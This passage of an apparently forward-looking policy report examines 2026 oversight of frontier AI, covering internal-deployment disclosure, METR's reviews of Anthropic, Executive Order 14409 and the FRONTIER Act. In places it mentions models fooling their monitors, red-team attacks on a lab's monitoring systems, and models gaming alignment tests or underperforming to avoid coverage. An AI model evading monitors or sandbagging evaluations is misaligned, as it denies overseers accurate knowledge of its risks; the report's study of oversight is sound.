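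Regulators also have trouble knowing what to ask for. New York's register will list large developers, but not the models they use. Both states will get summaries without the underlying data, and neither law gives officials a way to check those summaries independently. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work inside the plants and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

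*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends California's approach as a first step. Because lawmakers may get stuck with bad rules if they act too early and may leave people unprotected if they wait, it argues for starting with a law that produces evidence. It still calls on California to get better at evaluating models, collect enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. This case is reasonable if there are several years to improve the law, but an intelligence explosion might be over after the state had received only two or three summaries.

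### What a useful report would contain

None of these laws specifies what a company should tell regulators about a particular internal model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes questions in four categories. It also covers publicly available models if the developer relies on them for sensitive work such as AI research or producing training data.

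| Category | Example of a disclosure | Risk of disclosing it | Way to reduce the risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities | How far internal models surpass public ones in fields such as hacking | Rivals learn the company's plans and may race harder | Tell regulators first and publish a summary later |
| Usage | The share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | Rivals learn how the company works | Describe uses publicly only in general terms |
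| Safety measures | Whether the company has tested if a model can fool its monitors | Attackers or a misaligned model learn where the weaknesses are | Give the details only to trusted outsiders, through secure channels |
| Governance | Roughly how many employees can use the model, and how senior they are | A company may avoid examining itself closely, so that it has nothing embarrassing to report | Let outsiders review it confidentially |

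They suggest reporting every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of internal models changes significantly. If a company won't answer everything, they prioritise four things: which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, how the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones, what safety measures it has, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

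If companies honestly disclosed how their internal models compare in ability with their public ones, that would do more than any current rule to reveal a quiet transition to superintelligence. But the four priorities don't cover who can use the strongest model, which is among the most useful facts for anyone worried about the concentration of power.

Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders would struggle to verify such reports, but think companies have only weak incentives to mislead because a written record could embarrass them later. That seems too optimistic, since a company close to superintelligence would have a lot to gain from a few vague answers, and California's ban on misleading statements exempts those that are reasonable and made in good faith.

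### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows what an outside check can add. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low for the models the company had in mid-July, including the unreleased Model 2. The published version had redactions.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read Anthropic's internal version of the report but had no other access for the review. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

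Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. An argument based on limited ability also gets weaker as models become more capable, and it wouldn't apply to a superintelligent one.

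The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its own models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would have formed too favourable a view of that monitoring, even if every sentence in the report was true. Closer access has turned up weaknesses before. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, a METR employee, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

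A second review, based on much wider access, followed on 5 November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold Anthropic used as an early warning. That verdict came 16 weeks after the date it applied to, and by then Anthropic had trained Model 4.

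Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and that Anthropic could not veto the risk analysis they published, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic could still redact confidential information from the November review, but METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered.

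Some critics think this arrangement is far too weak. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to turn down the audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants METR, a power that banks don't have over their government supervisors.

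Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditors need clear claims and agreed standards to check them against, and that the study of how people might lose control of AI has neither. A company may report good scores on alignment tests because the model learned in training to do well on those tests. If evaluators rely on private evidence and their own judgment, outsiders can't learn from the result or build standards on it. Embedded evaluators may be the best check available for now, but the public still has to trust much of what they report without being able to verify it.

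### Proposals for closing the gaps

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research recommended in 2025 that companies treat internal deployment as a decision that needs its own safety checks. A company would test a model for scheming before giving it wide internal access, and write down who may use it and for what. An oversight body would review those decisions. The company would also share selected information with outsiders and draw up emergency plans with governments. This would set a clear point for assessing a model, which current laws don't do, but companies could ignore these recommendations unless governments made them compulsory.

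In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

If a company had to wait 90 days before using a new model to work on its successor, a quarterly summary would nearly always fall due first. With a 60-day wait, about a third of new models would start that work before any report was due, unless the company had to report each one separately.

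The wait would also set companies back more as AI improved. If a new model would raise the pace of research from 2 to 3 times the ordinary pace, a company that waited 90 days would lose three months of ordinary progress. If the model would raise the pace from 2 to 10 times, the company would lose two years' worth. Companies would be most tempted to cheat when the wait mattered most. They could also avoid the wait by improving a model in small steps, none of which made it "much stronger", as in the case of the January assessment. Evaluators inside the company would be more likely to notice this than an official who reads a summary.

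California lawmakers introduced similar proposals on 7 December. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, says SB 27 would limit the computing power companies can use for AI research and delay their use of new models in that research, while AB 1 would strengthen SB 53. He endorses both bills, but says he wouldn't have supported anything like SB 27 a year earlier. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that lawmakers want independent auditors stationed inside the leading companies. Under the U.S. House's *The Frontier Act* (2026), licensed private organisations would assess the largest developers' safety frameworks. A legal right of access would answer one of Gyges's complaints, because a company couldn't withdraw it.

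### Objections

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. The term describes an industry shaping the rules for its own benefit, usually to keep competitors out. The suspicion has some basis. A company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue can pay for auditors and wait three months much more easily than a start-up can. And Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing.

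But the wait would be an odd way to keep competitors out, because it would most burden the company with the strongest new model, and a rival that was still catching up might not have to wait at all. The charge is more convincing when applied to the details, such as who defines "much stronger" and which companies the law covers. Even if Amodei's motives were selfish, inspectors inside Anthropic could find problems that the public report left out.

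Disclosure also carries risks. A state office that holds confidential summaries from every leading developer would be an attractive target for foreign spies. If one company reported that it had moved most of its chips to automated research, its rivals might do the same, a danger that Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. AEI argues for limiting regulation to transparency rules, because AI changes too fast for lawmakers to prescribe exactly what companies should do. That argument is stronger against fixed limits on computing power than against inspections.

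Congress might also override the states. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that would create a federal framework and block state laws on AI model development for three years. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, so the states could lose their power to regulate model development during the years when a quiet transition is most likely.

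## Who can check what governments do with advanced AI?

In the United States, congressional committees, inspectors general and judges can all look into secret government use of AI, but they usually have to learn about it from the agencies they are checking. The main new federal arrangement of 2026, a voluntary review of models before release, lets officials see what companies have built but doesn't let anyone else see what officials do with those models.

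### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. The White House had postponed a signing ceremony in May over concerns about American competitiveness, and had cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text, the review works like this:

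1. The NSA and other agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that standard. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
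4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

Developers can decline the voluntary review under Trump's order, and officials can't use the order to require licences for AI models. But officials have other powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to cut off foreign access to Fable 5, and later that month OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. A company that saw this may not feel free to refuse a review.

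The 30 days of review come before the trusted partners get the model, so the public could wait much longer. Selected organisations had Mythos Preview for 63 days before Fable 5 went on sale. If a full 30-day review had come first, officials would have been 93 days ahead of the public. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, that is equivalent to about six months of ordinary progress.

The order's tests also cover only hacking. A model that could greatly speed up AI research would probably be good at hacking too, because both involve a lot of programming. But officials who tested only its hacking ability might not realise how close it was to superintelligence.

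The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, lists other weaknesses in the order. Major developers might not take part, the criteria might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money, and a government store of sensitive details about models would attract spies.

### The June memorandum

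Three days after the order, Trump directed military and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced frontier models widely available to their own staff "without delay", in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He also gave them 120 days to change how they buy AI, in order to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. The White House apparently thought many of these staff had less advanced models than the public, which fits the shortage of chips on classified networks.

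The memorandum also weakens a supplier's ability to refuse, one of the few outside checks on agencies. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable, weaken or substantially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This has a good military reason, since a supplier could otherwise switch off software during an operation. But Anthropic had used its position as a supplier to resist mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Under the new policy, agencies should end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against it. They can make exceptions for up to a year, which they must report to two of the president's advisers. The memorandum doesn't require them to tell Congress.

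Trump's memorandum does bar agencies from using AI to censor free speech, build in ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for obeying these limits, and the memorandum gives nobody a new right to sue if they don't. The privacy group EPIC complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it "pays lip service" to civil liberties. Trump also cancelled a 2024 memorandum by President Biden and its accompanying guidance, which had banned some uses outright, such as removing humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons. The more sensitive new rules were to go into a classified annex by early September, so the public can't tell whether they are stricter or looser than the old ones.

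A week later, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), Trump told agencies to keep an inventory of their national security computer systems and let the NSA's director see it. The director also assesses how secure those systems are. These checks could reveal an AI system that hackers could break into, but probably not one that officials were misusing, because the inventory only has to give the number of systems. The NSA is also one of the agencies most likely to have a powerful AI system, in which case it would be inspecting itself.

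### A framework the public can't read

On 4 August, officials showed the finished review framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The White House didn't plan to publish it, Nolan (2026) reported that week in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. Outsiders know about it mostly from people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

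According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, a covered frontier model must be closed, meaning outsiders can't download its weights. It must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but the framework doesn't clearly define either condition. Whether a model is covered therefore depends heavily on the judgment of the officials involved.

The framework leaves out open models, including, as Nolan points out, the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Anyone can test an open model after its release, which limits how much this exclusion adds to the risk of a quiet transition. But the developer could still use the model privately for months before release without any review.

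During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes "employees" to mean the company's own. If he is right, this limit is the only known part of the framework that restricts internal deployment. It would slow the company's research, as Amodei's proposed wait would, but the company could already have used the model for months before submitting it.

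Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This makes sense if the aim is to protect the public from a product, since a test of an early version may not apply to the version customers get. But a company may not plan to release its strongest model. No known provision of the framework would have required Anthropic to show officials Model 2, for example.

Anthropic could have volunteered the model, since the order lets developers ask about models under development. But a company that wanted to keep a model secret could follow every known rule by not planning to release it. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing this option in November. If companies start keeping their best models for internal use only, the government will review their second-best models.

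The secrecy seems to have lasted. Two months after the meeting, there were still no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

### How much of the review needs to be secret?

Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, accepts that governments should review powerful models before release and that some details of the tests should stay classified. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), she asks which models are covered, how long a review can last, who gets early access, how a developer can appeal, and what the public will learn. She thinks a developer, a customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer all five.

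Her question about time comes from the launch of GPT-5.6. Nobody had defined when the 30 days began, what would justify an extension or what would happen when they ran out. De Mooy would let the developer release the model at the end of the period unless the government cited a specific legal power to stop it. She also worries about early access, which she says about 100 organisations had under unpublished criteria. She mentions a report that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to stop publishing its assessments.

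De Mooy points to export controls as a precedent. For decades, the government published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds at which its controls applied, but kept its assessment methods classified. She wants similar public thresholds for AI, and at least yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided. If officials failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress. Yearly figures would come too late to warn anyone about a six-month transition, but she also wants prompt public notice whenever a review ends in a restriction.

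The Federation of American Scientists focuses on the NSA, whose director helps set the standard for a covered frontier model and then decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch mistakes. The federation proposes that research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the tests. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI companies. However, they are funded by the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would probably find it harder to resist pressure from the department than from AI companies.

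The NSA also has an interest in the outcome. It had already used Mythos Preview when Trump signed the order, and designating a model as covered gives the government a chance to use it early. Somebody outside the agency should therefore be able to see how it makes its decisions, though its interest doesn't mean it will abuse its role. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, and few civilian agencies could run such tests as well.

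Some critics want much less government involvement. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. Small developers and those with open models also worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

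Officials have good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A developer that knew them could train a model to do well on them, or to do badly to avoid being covered. If a test used real, unfixed flaws, publishing it would help criminals. These reasons don't apply to the number of models reviewed or the criteria for choosing partners.

Semafor is less worried, arguing that the government isn't hiding much because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". Nobody knows how to certify that an AI model is safe, so a secret framework is unlikely to contain a way to do it. The review mainly gives the government early notice of new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. This account of the tests is plausible, but early access to a powerful model is valuable even if the framework is unimpressive. By December, officials clearly did have something important to hide. They had known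 about the encryption weaknesses for some time, and they largely controlled when the public heard about them and how much it was told.

### Who can look inside a classified programme?

Congress, inspectors general, courts and budget committees were checking secret programmes long before AI became a concern. They have real powers, but all of them have missed important things because officials told them too little or too late.

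#### Congress

The law requires the executive branch to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. Members can question officials and read classified documents. If the NSA used a model to plan attacks on foreign networks, the committees should hear about it. But the agency decides how to describe its work, so it could report a much more capable model as a routine software upgrade. A member without technical advice might not ask anything further.

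The president can limit the first briefing on a covert action to eight congressional leaders. Briefings can stay restricted for years. The CIA began using harsh interrogation methods in 2002 but told only a few members of the Senate Intelligence Committee. The rest learned about the programme in September 2006, on the day President George W. Bush told the public. A transition to superintelligence could take far less time than that.

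Secret military programmes have separate rules. The Defense Department must normally give 30 days' notice to the committees that oversee its policy and budget before it starts a special access programme, its most tightly restricted kind. It can limit the details of the most sensitive of these to each committee's chair and senior opposition member. An AI system bought for one programme and later used for another might never trigger a new notice.

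Members of Congress who know a secret usually can't tell voters. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir." Wyden knew this was false, but he couldn't explain why without revealing classified information. The public found out three months later from Edward Snowden.

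The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say there. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Members rarely go that far, because their colleagues can punish them and agencies may stop trusting their committees. Members may also get the details wrong, as Senator Warner's brief remark about the Mythos exercise shows.

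#### Inspectors general

Inspectors general work inside agencies and can demand documents, interview staff and receive complaints from employees with security clearances. They could be especially useful for checking AI because an AI system can log every instruction it receives, while a commander's private conversation with an aide may leave no record. An inspector with the logs could see whether an official had asked the system to find weapons factories or to list political opponents.

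An inspector would need to know that an AI system existed and have logs to examine. Many classified chatbot systems erase each exchange after it ends. The defence secretary can block some investigations by the department's inspector general on national security grounds, but Congress must be told.

Officials can also delay a complaint on its way to Congress. In August 2019, an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found it credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress. Congress received it about six weeks after it was filed, and only because the inspector general defied a superior by telling congressional committees that it existed. Trump fired the inspector general the following April. In January 2025, Trump fired around 17 other inspectors general without giving Congress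 the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later ruled the firings unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors.

#### Courts

Judges on the secret surveillance court approve some of the ways agencies collect communications. They could, for example, limit how an AI system searches Americans' messages. But they have no general power to decide which models an agency buys or what it does with them abroad, and they usually hear only from the government.

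For almost three years, the NSA broke the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's rules on telephone records. Every day, it checked new records against a list of 17,835 phone numbers, of which only 1,935 met the legal standard. The judges found out in 2009 because the government told them. An AI system could make many more such searches and make them harder for a judge to understand.

To sue the government in an ordinary court, people have to show that it has harmed them. In 2013, the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance law because the challengers couldn't prove that anyone had spied on them. People secretly watched or manipulated by an AI system would have the same difficulty. A company that is happy with its secret contract has no reason to sue, but one that the government has harmed is in a better position to do so because it knows what the government did. Anthropic's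 lawsuit over its blacklisting, for example, made part of that dispute public.

#### The budget

Agencies can't legally spend money that Congress hasn't approved, so the spy agencies had to take their secret request for $9 billion to Congress. A government that wanted to build its own superintelligence would need far more. Congress's control of the budget is therefore probably the best check on a large new government programme.

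Reviewing government spending is a much weaker check when a government uses a company's model than when it builds its own, because the company has already paid to develop the model. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to US federal agencies for $1. A charge that small would not have stood out to someone searching the accounts for signs of a superintelligence.

Officials can also find money elsewhere. In the 1980s, after Congress stopped funding rebels in Nicaragua, White House staff kept supplying them using donations from foreign governments and profits from secret arms sales to Iran. An AI company that wanted the president's favour could donate computing power in the same way.

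#### A secret kept in the White House

All four checks would be weakest if the president and a few advisers used a company's model directly. The White House has no inspector general, and presidents often claim the right to keep their advisers' discussions from Congress. If the model ran on the company's own computers, there might be no new programme to report and no new spending to approve. Kokotajlo expects something close to this, with executives telling the White House before anyone else. Someone involved would probably have to disclose the arrangement before any of the official checks could begin.

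Other countries don't have a clear solution either. In Britain, a committee of parliamentarians oversees the intelligence agencies, but ministers can withhold sensitive information from it. In China, the Communist Party controls the legislature, the courts and the army, so no independent body could inspect a secret AI programme.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill on 23 July that would put a civilian department in charge of overseeing frontier models. Trahan told Nolan that this work belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". The table compares the bill with the order and the unpublished framework. Its description of the bill comes from the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

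| | Executive Order 14409 and the framework | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | The NSA's director designates models; several agencies review them | An under secretary in the Commerce Department |
| Compulsory? | No | Yes |
| Which models | Closed models above a classified threshold | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Models used only internally | Reviewed only if the developer offers them | Large developers must report catastrophic risks from them |
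| Outside checks | None known | Yearly audits, plus licensed private assessors for the largest developers |
| What the public sees | Very little | Safety frameworks, redacted audit reports and a register of developers |
| Power to stop a model | None in the order itself | Emergency orders, which Congress receives and courts can review |
| Government's own use | Not reviewed | Lawful federal activity doesn't count as a catastrophic risk |

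The bill would do much more than the framework to reveal what companies use internally. Large developers would have to explain how they decide whether to use a model themselves and whether to release it. The private assessors could see unredacted records at any time. If they concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

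The secretary could then restrict the model, even if the company used it only for its own research. A first order would last up to 45 days. A longer one would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. These rules would improve on how the government handled Fable 5. The letter that took Fable 5 offline also came from a civilian agency, the Commerce Department, but the government didn't publish it. Civilian control alone wouldn't make such decisions open, but written reasons and a duty to inform Congress would help.

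As in California, a company with almost no sales would escape the stronger duties, including the reports on internal use. Those duties apply only to large developers, defined as those with more than $50 million in revenue over three years and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development.

The bill would do far less to check governments. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) excludes the "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, much as California's law does. An assessor might discover that a company's model was dangerous, but would have no clear duty to report that the NSA was using it to break into foreign networks. The bill's duties also fall on developers that operate in commerce, so it might not cover a model that an agency built for itself. Congress would still depend mostly on its own committees and on inspectors general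 to check the government's use of AI.

The bill would benefit opponents of state regulation by stopping states from imposing their own rules on frontier AI safety reports, audits and incidents. State attorneys general who opted in could still enforce the federal law and seek its penalties, but California and New York couldn't add stricter requirements if the federal ones proved too weak.

The bill's prospects in 2026 were poor. In August, after the Hugging Face intrusion, another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. By mid-September, the chance to pass AI legislation before the midterm elections had almost gone,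 according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that lawmakers hadn't agreed on what to do and that Trump still opposed regulation.

Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Once it became law, companies would have at least a year to publish their first safety frameworks. Even if the new Congress passed it on its first day, the frameworks wouldn't be due until 2028, after the year in which Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers.
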